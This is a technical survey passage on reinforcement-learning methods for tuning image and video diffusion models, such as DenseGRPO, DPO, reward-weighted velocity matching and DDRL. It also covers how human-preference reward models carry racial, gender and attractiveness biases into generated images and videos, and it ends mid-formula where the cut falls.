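Flow-GRPO gives every step of a trajectory the same advantage, even if one step improved the picture and the next one damaged it. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, estimate what each step contributed. From each partly denoised image, they run the deterministic sampler to the end and score the result. If Rₜ is the score of the picture finished from time t, the step from t to t − 1 earns

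ΔRₜ = Rₜ₋₁ − Rₜ

Suppose a trajectory has three random steps. The picture finished from the starting noise would score 0.2, and those finished after each step would score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. DenseGRPO rewards each step by the change in score, so the rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, which add up to the total improvement of 0.4. If the final picture scored above its group's average, Flow-GRPO would reinforce all three steps, while DenseGRPO could still discourage the second.

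This needs no extra reward model, but the trainer has to finish and score a picture for every step, which adds computation. At Flow-GRPO's usual noise setting, nearly all late steps had negative rewards, because so much noise near the end almost always makes a picture worse. Deng and colleagues therefore set the noise level separately for each step, aiming for a mix of positive and negative rewards.

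The survey counts more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO. In one family of methods, which includes TreeGRPO and BranchGRPO, several images share the first part of a trajectory and then split, so differences in their rewards must come from the steps after the split.

### Learning from pairs of images

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of images in which one is better than the other. If people choose the better image, DPO needs no reward model.

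DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into the probability of a choice. Using the same relation as PRDP, it replaces that difference with β times a difference between log-probabilities under the trained and base models. It then maximizes the probability of the choices in the data.

The log-probability of a finished image has no usable formula, so image models need a stand-in. Let E_θ(x) be the average squared error of the velocity prediction when the program adds noise to image x:

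E_θ(x) = average of ‖v_θ(xₜ, t) − (ε − x)‖²

A model that gives an image a high probability tends to denoise it well, so −E_θ(x) can replace log p_θ(x). For a better image w and a worse image l, the DPO loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β · {[E_base(w) − E_θ(w)] − [E_base(l) − E_θ(l)]})

Suppose the base model's error is 0.20 on both images. Training lowers the error on the better image to 0.18 and raises it on the worse one to 0.21. The difference in braces is then 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03, and with β = 50 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20. The loss falls as the model gets more accurate at denoising the better image and less accurate at denoising the worse one.

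Published comparisons disagree about how well DPO works. In the DanceGRPO experiments, it raised the HPS score only from 0.239 to 0.241. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, an online form of DPO, which keeps making new training pairs from recent versions of the model, came second to Flow-GRPO. Li and colleagues found that online DPO gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium a slightly higher ImageReward score than MixGRPO did (1.500 against 1.485) but a lower HPS score (0.313 against 0.342). All three comparisons were run by researchers promoting a different method, who may not have tuned DPO as well as their own.

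### Weighting the ordinary loss by reward

*Advantage Weighted Matching* uses the same stand-in in an even simpler method. Ordinary REINFORCE raises the average of A · log p_θ(x), where A is the advantage of image x. Replacing log p_θ(x) with −E_θ(x) gives the loss A · E_θ(x), which is the ordinary flow-matching loss on the model's own images, multiplied by their advantages.

Choi and colleagues propose dropping the detour through probabilities and starting from the weighted loss itself. Their method, reward-based velocity matching (RVM), has four stages:

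1. The model generates images with any sampler, including a fast deterministic one.
2. A reward model scores each finished image x₀, and the program turns the score into a weight r.
3. The program adds new noise ε to the image, giving xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε.
4. The network predicts the velocity at xₜ and the program updates its weights.

The loss is

L = ½ · average of [r · ‖v_θ − (ε − x₀)‖² + β · ‖v_θ − v_anchor‖²]

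where v_anchor is the prediction of a reference model, such as the base model. A positive r pulls the prediction towards the velocity that leads to the image, and a negative r pushes it away. The second term limits how far the prediction can move. The program doesn't have to store the denoising steps or compute any probability ratio.

An example shows how the two terms interact. Suppose a noisy pixel could equally well have come from either of two finished images. The good one has a reward weight of 1 and a velocity of −1.2, and the bad one has a weight of −1 and a velocity of −0.4. The anchor predicts the average, −0.8. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

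v = (β · v_anchor + average of r · velocity) / (β + average of r)

With β = 2, this is (−1.6 − 0.4) / (2 + 0) = −1.0, so the prediction moves halfway from the anchor to the good image. With β = 0, the denominator is zero and the loss has no minimum, so the loss doesn't stop the prediction from moving further away. The trainer then has to rely on small updates and stopping training in time.

Because of the negative weights, the model also learns what to avoid, unlike in the reward-weighted training that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison.

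### Why the target is less noisy

Flow-GRPO's update is a weighted regression too, as Choi and colleagues show by rearranging the formula for a random step. But its target is the direction of the jump the sampler took, including the fresh noise. For the pixel in the first example, the random part of that target has a standard deviation of 1.03, almost as large as the velocity of −1.2. Any one target is therefore mostly chance, though the average over many samples is still useful.

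RVM's target points to the finished image instead, so noise from a single step doesn't affect it. Some variation remains, because different images can lead to the same noisy state. The formula shows that RVM removes one source of noise, but not that its whole gradient is always less noisy.

### One loss behind several methods

The RVM loss also connects methods that their inventors had derived in other ways. Its gradient with respect to the predicted velocity v is

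r · (v − v_target) + β · (v − v_anchor)

where v_target is ε − x₀. Reinforce Adjoint Matching, or RAM, comes from control theory. It trains the network towards the target

v_base + r · (v_target − v)

and treats this target as fixed while computing the gradient. Subtracting it from v and rearranging gives r · (v − v_target) + (v − v_base), which is the RVM gradient with the base model as anchor and β = 1.

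DiffusionNFT comes from contrastive learning. It forms two velocities on opposite sides of an anchor, which is a moving average of recent versions of the model:

v₊ = v_anchor + b · (v − v_anchor) and v₋ = v_anchor − b · (v − v_anchor)

A score q between 0 and 1 says how good the image is. The loss pulls v₊ towards the target with weight q and v₋ towards it with weight 1 − q. Pulling v₋ towards a bad image pushes v away from it, since the two lie on opposite sides. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is

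q · (v₊ − v_target) − (1 − q) · (v₋ − v_target) = b · (v − v_anchor) − r · (v_target − v_anchor)

with r = 2q − 1. This equals the RVM gradient with β = b − r. Choi and colleagues used b = 0.1, and an image one standard deviation above average has r = 0.2. For that image alone, the best velocity lies twice as far from the anchor as the target does, so DiffusionNFT deliberately overshoots.

| Method | Anchor | Anchor strength β |
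|---|---|---|
| Advantage Weighted Matching | Base model | Constant |
| RAM | Base model | 1 |
| DiffusionNFT | Moving average of recent models | b − r |
| RVM | Any, or none | Chosen by the trainer |

The methods also scale their rewards differently, and each of the others fixes some choices that RVM leaves open. If one method does better in a test, the cause may be its anchor or reward scale rather than the theory behind it.

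### Cost and quality of velocity matching

Choi and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text. RVM trained on four rewards: lettering, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1. The run took about 41 hours on six H100 GPUs, or roughly 250 GPU-hours.

| Method | Lettering | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.290 | 0.280 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
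| Advantage Weighted Matching | 0.80 | 20.70 | 0.301 | 0.206 | 4.53 | −0.13 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.93 | 22.09 | 0.307 | 0.277 | 5.17 | 0.97 |
| PEPG | 0.94 | 22.93 | 0.315 | 0.302 | 5.33 | 1.34 |
| RVM | 0.95 | 23.03 | 0.312 | 0.310 | 5.56 | 1.34 |

RVM beat Flow-GRPO on every measure, but the comparison looks uneven. The Flow-GRPO scores for lettering, aesthetics and ImageReward match the original paper's scores for a model trained only on lettering. A model also trained on PickScore and HPS should score higher on both. PEPG, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, estimates probability ratios and scored almost as well as RVM, which doesn't use them. Dropping the ratios simplified training on this task but didn't clearly improve the pictures.

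On Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters, a training iteration with 256 videos took 5.8 processor-hours with RVM, 13.5 with Flow-GRPO and 14.5 with DanceGRPO. RVM saved time by training at fewer noise levels and by sampling without classifier-free guidance, which doubles the number of network evaluations.

The group also estimates that the whole run takes 525 processor-hours with RVM and 6,171 with DanceGRPO, or 11.8 times as many. Most of that gap comes from the length of the runs, since the DanceGRPO estimate assumes 220 iterations of 512 videos and RVM ran for 90 iterations of 256. The figures don't show how long each method takes to reach the same quality.

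On VBench, a video benchmark, RVM scored 84.13 overall, compared with 82.95 for DiffusionNFT, 81.95 for RAM and 75.91 for Flow-GRPO. The base model scored 76.02 without guidance but 83.10 with it, so RVM's lead over ordinary guided sampling is only about one point. With 4 sampling steps instead of 16, that lead grew to about 18 points, as RVM's score fell to 82.29 and the guided base model's fell to 64.39.

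The choice of reward mattered more than the choice among the velocity-based methods. When Choi and colleagues trained RVM on scores for text match, visual quality and motion quality, the videos nearly stopped moving. A measure of movement fell from 54.17 to 2.78, although one of the rewards was supposed to cover motion. Replacing the visual-quality reward with a human preference model raised the overall score from 71.04 to 80.39, but the movement score was still only 5.56. Adding a reward that measured movement directly raised the movement score to 75.00 and the overall score to 84.13. Changing the rewards thus raised the overall score by 13 points, while the scores of RVM, DiffusionNFT and RAM differed by about two.

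### Anchoring training to data

The anchors described so far are all predictions of an earlier model. Data-regularized reinforcement learning (DDRL), which Ye and colleagues proposed in December 2025, instead uses the ordinary denoising loss to anchor training to a collection of images.

Its theory depends on the direction of the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. DPOK and Flow-GRPO use the reverse direction, which averages over images from the trained model. DDRL uses the forward direction, which averages over the data:

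reverse KL = average over the model's images of log(p_model / p_base)

forward KL = average over the data of log(p_data / p_model)

Suppose half the data are photographs and half are drawings, the base model reproduces this split, and further training shifts the model to 99% photographs. The reverse KL is 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.5) = 0.64. The forward KL is 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.01) = 1.61. If drawings disappear entirely, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL becomes infinite. The forward KL therefore penalizes a model much more for losing something in the data.

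The forward KL is also evaluated only on images from the data, so it doesn't rely on the base model's predictions for unfamiliar images. Ye and colleagues see reliance on those predictions as the weakness of the usual penalty. Since p_data doesn't depend on the weights, minimizing the forward KL amounts to raising the model's probability of the data, and the denoising loss is the usual proxy for that. Training no longer requires a copy of the base model in memory.

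The practical DDRL algorithm drops a coefficient in front of the denoising loss for stability, and it uses ordinary group-normalized rewards instead of the transformed reward in the proof. Because of these differences from the theory, the evidence for DDRL has to come mainly from experiments.

The group used more than a million processor-hours and thousands of human judgements in those experiments, mostly to tune the 2-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's video model. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues' preference run took about 1,550 processor-hours, though that was a single run and the million covers a whole programme of experiments. According to NVIDIA's project page, people preferred DDRL's videos and images to those of the other methods.

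Developers often fine-tune a model on selected examples before they start reinforcement learning, but one experiment suggests that DDRL could make this stage unnecessary. When the group applied DDRL directly to the pretrained model, the rewards were about as high and the denoising loss was nearly the same (0.119 against 0.121), apparently because the denoising term had the same effect as the fine-tuning.

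A trainer who uses DDRL still has to choose which images to anchor to. Web images and the base model's own images both bring the web's biases back into training. A balanced collection could support the correction instead, but someone would have to choose the balance and build the collection.

### Use in released models

Xue and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that developers of production models relied mainly on DPO and on reward-gradient methods such as ReFL, because earlier policy gradients had been unstable at scale. Company researchers have since put considerable effort into newer methods: DanceGRPO at ByteDance, Flow-GRPO at Kuaishou, MixGRPO at Tencent and DenseGRPO at Alibaba.

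JoyAI-Image's developers tuned it with Flow-GRPO, taking the method from research into a product. The largest image model in this line of work is Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0, which has about 80 billion parameters. Li and colleagues tuned it with MixGRPO on 512 processors and report a speedup of about 70% over methods that train every step. Their experiment shows that MixGRPO works at this size, but not how Tencent trained the version it released.

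These studies describe rewards for aesthetic quality, fit to the prompt, lettering, composition and motion, so none of the rewards guards against the increased skew in skin tones that Zhang and colleagues found after training on ImageReward alone.

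## Do models of human preference carry demographic biases of their own?

Tuning Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward alone made the distribution of skin tones in its images less even, although ImageReward is supposed to measure only how good a picture is. One possible explanation is that the reward model scores pictures of some groups higher than pictures of others. Abdel Magid and colleagues have since tested this by comparing the scores that reward models give to people of different races and genders, and Cai and colleagues by following the bias from the preference data through the reward models to finished videos.

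### Collecting the preferences

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 were each trained on a different collection of human choices. To build ImageReward's collection, ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues picked 10,000 varied prompts from the 1.8 million in DiffusionDB and took four to nine existing images for each. Staff of an annotation company rated every image for realism, fit to the prompt and overall quality, flagged problems such as violence, and then ranked the images for each prompt. They worked with machine translations of the prompts into Chinese. Of these annotators, 95.8% had been to college, and the researchers had rejected applicants who agreed too rarely with the researchers and with other annotators.

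The choices in *Pick-a-Pic* came from people who wanted the pictures. They found the web app through social media and could declare a tie if they liked both images equally. After each choice, the app replaced the losing image with a new one. PickScore learned from 583,747 of these choices. In 2026, *FestDPO* trained on the 851,293 pairs in the dataset's larger second version.

*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes the third collection, HPDv2. The researchers hired 57 contractors, 32 women and 25 men, most of them aged 25 to 35. For each training prompt, one contractor ranked four images.

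| | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
| Prompts | 8,878 from DiffusionDB | 37,523 from the app's users | About 108,000 from DiffusionDB and photo captions |
| Images | Stable Diffusion | Several Stable Diffusion variants | Nine generators and real photographs |
| Choices | 136,892 | 583,747 | 798,090 |
| People choosing | Company annotators | 4,375 app users | 57 contractors |
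| Starting model | BLIP | CLIP | CLIP |

### Where skew can enter

The pictures of people that raters see depend on the prompts. In ImageRewardDB, 3,360 prompts, over a third of the total, are about people, and they come from early users of Stable Diffusion, who favored certain styles. Wu and colleagues found that 28.5% of DiffusionDB prompts mention the art website ArtStation and 15% name a single fantasy artist, Greg Rutkowski. For HPDv2, they had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts to remove such style words, and they added images from other generators. They describe HPDv2 as collected to eliminate bias, but they mean these two corrections, neither of which deals with race or gender.

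Wu and colleagues calculated that prompts repeated more than 50 times make up 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic but 34.9% of the examples. PickScore's training partly corrected for this imbalance by giving each example less weight the more often its prompt appeared.

The images that raters compare come from generators that already have biases. Suppose a generator draws Black faces with more distortions than white faces because it was trained on fewer Black faces. Even raters with no racial bias will then pick white faces more often if they choose the cleaner picture, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score white faces higher.

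Raters can also be biased, and in HPDv2 and ImageRewardDB only one person ranked each set of training images, so there was no second rater to balance them. Wu and colleagues report their contractors' gender, age, education and employment, but not their ethnicity or nationality. On test images with several raters, agreement was about 93% when one generator was far better than the other, but only 65% between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. A rater's slight preference for one kind of face is more likely to decide a close comparison like this.

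Even a small bias among raters affects the scores. If raters choose the image of a white person in 55% of pairs that are otherwise equally good, the Bradley–Terry formula scores images of white people log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 higher.

Asking annotators to flag harmful images doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues asked theirs to flag any image that demeaned a protected group, and nobody flagged one. A picture of a male engineer demeans nobody, and a person judging one image at a time can't see that nearly all the engineers are men.

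Preference models may also inherit biases from the models they were fine-tuned from. PickScore and HPSv2 started from CLIP. ImageReward started from BLIP, another model of images and text, and Xu and colleagues got their best results by leaving 70% of BLIP's transformer layers unchanged.

Some of these choices carry over to newer datasets. The dataset behind *HPSv3* (2025) keeps HPDv2's prompts and adds images from newer generators, along with real photographs that an aesthetic predictor ranked in the top 10% of their category. The predictor's scores therefore helped determine what HPSv3 was trained on.

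### Evidence in the choices themselves

Cai and colleagues looked for demographic preferences in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. They used language and vision models to find pictures of people doing one of 42 activities, such as cooking or driving, and selected pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. Raters tended to prefer the image of the man for 18 of the 26 activities with enough pairs in HPDv2, and the image of the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic.

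If a coin toss decided which gender each activity favoured, at least 18 of 26 would favour men about 4% of the time, and at least 11 of 18 would favour women about 24% of the time. The counts are therefore some evidence of a preference for men in HPDv2, but very little evidence of a preference for women in Pick-a-Pic.

The group also reports a strong preference for white people, who account for 43% of the ethnicity preferences in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. These shares are hard to interpret on their own. If 43% of the people in the available images were white, raters who ignored ethnicity would produce the same figure.

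### Scoring matched images

A more direct test is to give a reward model two pictures that differ only in the person shown. Abdel Magid and colleagues used three existing collections of matched images, one of faces and two of people in workplaces and other settings. They scored the images against prompts describing a character trait, a belief or an occupation, such as "a photo of a dishonest person".

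HPS and ImageReward ranked images of white people highest on average and those of Asian people lowest. The order was the same for positive and negative prompts, so it can't come from a link between white faces and good qualities. PickScore and CLIP showed smaller differences. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether the picture matches the text, ranked images of white people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones.

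Among the 30 prompts with the largest score gaps between men and women for each reward model, an average of about 27 named an occupation. The group compared these gaps with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures and found that the more women work in an occupation, the higher the reward models generally scored women relative to men. However, men also scored higher in a substantial number of occupations where most workers are women, while women did not score higher in those where most workers are men.

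The gaps in occupations probably come partly from how these models score the match between a picture and its prompt. If most of the nurses in a model's training data are women, a picture of a woman will tend to match the word "nurse" better than a picture of a man. The gaps were smaller in a collection of pictures where uniforms and backgrounds also indicated the job, which fits this explanation. Using such a model as the reward would push an image model towards the stereotype for each occupation, even when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

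In the matched images, earrings, facial hair and small background details sometimes change along with race or gender, and some of the prompts are unlike the reward models' training prompts. But the rankings were consistent across the three collections, so they are less likely to come from a quirk of one collection.

Cai and colleagues got a different result for race. They used FLUX to make 100 pictures for each combination of activity and ethnicity, then scored the pictures against prompts about "a person". HPSv2.0 gave white people the lowest average score of the seven ethnic groups, and HPSv2.1, a later version, gave them the second lowest.

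The two studies used different images, prompts and ethnic categories, and possibly different versions of HPS. FLUX also generated each group's pictures separately, so the groups may differ in setting or quality as well as ethnicity. Abdel Magid and colleagues used matched images, which control for these differences better, so their finding is stronger evidence about race itself. The conflicting results are still a reason not to assume that HPS favours white people in every kind of picture.

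### Optimising the noise

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested what happens when a program alters images to raise their reward. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the image generator unchanged and adjusts only the starting noise ε. Each update is

ε ← ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, c), c)]

where G(ε, c) is the image that the generator makes from noise ε and prompt c, and R is the reward. K is a regularising term that restrains the noise, λ sets the weight of the reward, and η is the step size. The program repeats the update 100 times for each image.

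To study race, the group needed noise that produced a particular kind of person from a neutral prompt, such as a Black female doctor from "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Image generators rarely do this, so the program searched for suitable noise in two stages, first with a prompt that named the gender and then with the neutral one. Reference pictures guided the search, which covered 15 occupations, four races and two genders.

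To classify the people in images generated before and after optimisation, the researchers used CLIP to find which demographic group's average photograph each image most resembled. The photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender.

Optimising for HPS turned 89.2% of the images of non-white people into images of white people. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP, while images that initially showed white people mostly continued to do so. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

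The starting noise for these images was hard to find, so almost any change might have made the generator return to what it usually draws, which is often a white person. Two results suggest that the rewards were also responsible. Maximising the CLIP reward turned far fewer people white than maximising HPS did, and when the group minimised the reward instead, more of the non-white people kept their original race. With HPS and ImageReward, minimising the reward even turned some people from other groups Black.

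PickScore had its most striking effect on clothing and poses. The prompts for this test named a person's gender and sometimes their race and an activity, such as a woman eating a pizza. An automatic classifier sorted the images into four levels of sexual content, and any level above neutral counted as sexualised. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin, measured as a share of the visible person, rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

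The training data is a likely cause. *Pick-a-Pic* reports filtering prompts and banning users who generated sexual content, but acknowledges that some such content remained. An earlier audit, cited by Abdel Magid and colleagues, found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. However, the optimisation experiment doesn't show which examples led PickScore to reward such images.

These results come from ReNO, not reinforcement learning. ReNO optimises each image separately by following the reward's gradient and never changes the generator's weights. Reinforcement learning does change them, usually with some limit on how far the model can move. The generators here were also fast, single-step models, which Abdel Magid and colleagues say have bias problems of their own. The 89.2% figure therefore shows the direction in which HPS shifts images and how far they can move with few constraints, but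 it doesn't predict how many people would turn white if a developer tuned a model on HPS.

### Why small gaps in reward matter

A slight difference in average reward between groups can have a large effect on a trained model. With a KL penalty of strength β, as in PRDP, the best possible model multiplies the base model's probability of each image by exp(r / β), then rescales. If every image of group k earns the same reward rₖ, the group's share changes from sₖ to

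new share of k = sₖ · exp(rₖ / β) / Σⱼ sⱼ · exp(rⱼ / β)

Suppose a base model draws men 80% of the time and women 20%, and images of men receive a reward that is higher by exactly β. The weight for men becomes 0.8 × 2.718 = 2.17, while the weight for women stays at 0.2. The new split is about 92% men and 8% women.

| Reward for men minus reward for women | Share of men in the best model |
|---|---|
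| −2β | 35% |
| −β | 60% |
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.1β | 82% |
| 0.5β | 87% |
| β | 92% |
| 2β | 97% |

The effect depends on the ratio of the gap to β, so a gap that looks small on the reward model's own scale can still matter. In the earlier example, a 55:45 lean among raters produced a gap of 0.20. With β = 0.2, that gap would shift an 80:20 split to 92:8. DPOK's main settings amount to β = 0.001 in units of ImageReward score, so a gap of 0.001 would cause the same shift.

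This calculation is idealised, because real training usually stops well short of the best possible model. Rewards also vary within each group, so the formula must use the group's average of exp(r / β), which depends on more than the average reward. If rewards follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, that average is exp(m / β + s² / 2β²). Suppose images of men and women have the same mean reward, but the standard deviation is β for men and half that for women. The men's share would still rise from 80% to 85%, because the wider spread puts more men among the highest-scoring images, and an audit that compared only average scores would miss the change.

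A small gap in reward can matter even without a KL penalty. Flow-GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so a slight preference for one skin tone can determine which of 24 otherwise similar portraits get positive advantages.

### From reward models to videos

Cai and colleagues tested whether biases in reward models carry over into the models tuned with them. They tuned copies of a fast version of VideoCrafter2, a text-to-video model, with different rewards but otherwise identical training. The prompts named an activity and an ethnicity but no gender, as in "an East Asian person is baking cookies". Each model generated ten videos for each of the 294 prompts, and three vision-language models voted on the gender of the person shown.

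The gender score is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by their total. It runs from −1 for all women to 1 for all men, and 0 is an even split. The middle column below gives each reward model's bias in standard deviations. The group measured this on the FLUX images as the model's average score for images of men minus its average score for images of women. For the last two rows, the group deliberately trained the reward model to favour one gender.

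| Reward used for tuning | Reward model's gap, men minus women | Gender score of the videos | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.803 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.604 | 0.912 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.098 | 0.227 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.116 | 0.371 | 69% |
| Trained to favour men | 1.528 | 0.958 | 98% |
| Trained to favour women | −0.745 | 0.308 | 65% |

In all five cases, the videos moved in the direction of the reward model's bias. HPSv2.0 increased the male skew of an already male-dominated model, while HPSv2.1, another version of the same reward model, removed most of the skew. Its developers trained HPSv2.1 on a newer dataset that they haven't released, so outsiders can't check why the two versions differ.

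The size of a preference model's bias poorly predicted how much it changed the videos. HPSv2.1 had a much smaller gap than the model trained to favour women, yet it shifted the videos further. The average gaps for HPSv2.1 and PickScore were also statistically indistinguishable from that of CLIP, the starting model for HPSv2.1.

One possible reason is that standardising the scores hides how widely each reward model's scores vary, and that spread affects the strength of the training signal. Scores for FLUX images may also not predict scores for video frames well. Gender may not be the feature these models reward most directly, since *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that HPSv2.1 and PickScore favour attractive faces. Testing a reward model on still images can therefore reveal a possible problem, but it can't replace testing the tuned model.

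Tuning with HPSv2.0 also made the videos more coherent, but more consistently male. The person's apparent gender changed in at least one frame in 11.5% of the original model's videos, compared with only 1.7% after tuning.

### Did tuning change the ethnic mix?

The published ethnicity scores seem to show a large improvement. When prompts specified only "a person", the over-representation of white people fell from 0.641 to 0.367 with HPSv2.0 and to 0.429 with HPSv2.1. Each score is a group's share minus one seventh, which Cai and colleagues define as an equal share.

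But in the table, the scores add up to zero across just the groups that appeared in the videos. This suggests that the calculation used a different equal share each time, such as one half when only two groups appeared. Adding these equal shares back gives the actual percentages of white people:

| Reward used for tuning | White people in the videos |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | 93% |
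| PickScore | 88% |

A second table in the paper counts the groups differently but gives almost the same percentages. So most of the apparent improvement probably comes from the change in baseline. A separate diversity index, which measures the chance that two random videos show people of different ethnicities, didn't change significantly with any of the three rewards.

(The paper's text also reports a fall of 0.4352 in Latino representation under HPSv2.1. In the table, that number is the change in the gender score for Latino people.)

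HPSv2.1 brought men and women much closer to balance while leaving the people at least as white as before. PickScore also reduced the male skew in these videos, although it sexualised women in the noise experiments. A developer who measured only gender balance would have seen an improvement with both models.

### How far the video results extend

The video experiment is closer to reinforcement learning than the noise experiment because it changes the model's weights. But it used a reward-gradient method for only 200 training steps, combined with the model's ordinary training loss. Cai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning could affect bias differently. The only direct evidence from reinforcement learning here is the loss of skin-tone balance after ImageReward training, and it comes from a single image model.

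Combining rewards can also change the outcome. The group tested T2V-Turbo, a released model its developers had tuned from VideoCrafter2 with HPSv2.1 and two other rewards. T2V-Turbo showed men in 92% of videos, compared with 88% for VideoCrafter2, although HPSv2.1 alone had greatly reduced the share of men in the controlled experiment. The other rewards or differences in training must have outweighed the effect of HPSv2.1.

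In InstructVideo, which was tuned with HPSv2.0, the share of men rose only from 74% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. So even a strongly biased reward doesn't always produce a large change.

Preference tuning can increase or reduce the base model's skew, depending on the reward model, the training and the attribute, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that it makes bias worse.

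### A reward that leans the other way

The model trained to favour women was an attempt to use this effect as a correction. Cai and colleagues paired FLUX images of a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same activity, and labelled the image of the woman as better in every pair. With 100 images of each gender for each combination of 42 activities and seven ethnicities, this gave 2.94 million pairs. They added about 538,000 pairs without faces from HPDv2 and fine-tuned CLIP on the combined data. Reversing the labels produced the model that favoured men.

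They chose a biased reward because they thought a neutral one would reinforce the existing imbalance. According to the formula above, a neutral reward would preserve the imbalance, not increase it. Either way, it wouldn't correct a model that draws men 90% of the time. As with the coffee cups seen from above, an even split would require a reward gap of about 2.2β, this time in favour of women.

However, the same gap wouldn't suit every activity. If the base model drew men 60% of the time for another activity, a gap of 2.2β would reduce their share to about 14%. In the experiment, the correction reduced the share of men to 55% among East Asian people but only to 70% among Black people. The group also found marked shifts towards women in activities such as baking, sleeping and sweeping, where a correction can easily become a stereotype. An average near zero could therefore hide activities skewed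 in opposite directions.

Cai and colleagues suggest mixing pairs that favour men with pairs that favour women until the overall bias is as small as possible. They warn that someone could use the same technique to exclude a group on purpose, and say the people affected should help decide what fair representation means.

Even with the right mixture, the preference would be fixed and would keep shifting the model after it had reached balance. Fair-GRPO avoids this because its reward depends on the current counts. But it has to score sets of images, whereas a counter-biased preference model can score one image at a time and fits into existing training programs without other changes.

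## Does optimising for preference narrow what a model can draw?

Preference models favour more than particular races and genders. Training on them can also make faces prettier, surfaces glossier and pictures for the same prompt more alike. Three different problems can cause this:

- **Biased scores:** the reward model scores some kinds of image higher for reasons unrelated to their quality or the prompt.
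- **Over-optimisation:** training continues after the score has stopped tracking quality, so the pictures get worse while the score rises.
- **Diversity collapse:** the model concentrates on a few high-scoring pictures for each prompt, even if those pictures are good and their scores are fair.

These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone. A model could draw a thousand different faces that are all attractive, or draw the same plain, perfectly rendered face a thousand times.

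### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Harvey Mannering, Zhiwu Huang and Adam Prügel-Bennett tested whether people confuse an attractive face with a good image. They had 47 people each rank 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the images as AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

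The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, which should differ little in image quality. People tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked to judge "image fidelity/quality". If attractiveness made no difference, a result this strong would appear in about two studies in a thousand. The tendency was stronger among people who ranked by aesthetic preference.

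People asked which picture they like can reasonably prefer an attractive face. Their answer becomes misleading when a developer treats it as a measure of image quality, so the result for fidelity is more worrying. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

The group also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard based on Elo ratings. Attractive generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead of unattractive real ones, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 Elo points, but the gap in attractiveness was also smaller (10 points instead of 34). The researchers chose these match-ups to show a weakness, so the figures don't measure how distorted any existing leaderboard is.

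Preference models learn from choices like these. Mannering and colleagues tested five of them by using an editing model to vary 40 attributes, such as hair colour, age and attractiveness, one at a time in 100 face photographs. They measured how strongly each attribute correlated with each model's score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of the models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. CLIP, from which PickScore and HPS were fine-tuned, showed no such pattern, which suggests that the preference data introduced it.

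An edit can change more than the intended attribute, so the group also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data included real photographs. The correlation between attractiveness and score fell to 0.35, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores.

### From the score to the picture

In two fine-tuning experiments, the bias reached the generated faces. One used AlignProp to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1, and the other used DRaFT to tune a model that draws only faces on PickScore. In both runs, the average attractiveness of the faces, which a separate network estimated from 0 to 1, rose over three passes through the training data. The faces also became younger and more female, and in the DRaFT run many faces that had not looked white came to look white. Both methods follow the reward's gradient, so these runs don't show how large the effect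 would be with a policy gradient.

The clearest conflict with a user's wishes came from ReNO, which adjusts an image generator's starting noise but leaves the generator unchanged. The generator PixArt-α initially followed the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", producing faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15. After 20 steps of optimising the noise for the preference score HPSv2.1, that average was 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, although the images now contradicted the prompt. In a longer run with 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male.

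The network that estimated attractiveness agreed with human labels on 81% of test photographs. Its error rate is far too small to explain a change from 0.15 to 0.87.

### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For other prompts, they adjust the original score S using the predicted attractiveness A:

Ŝ = S + β₀ · A + β₁

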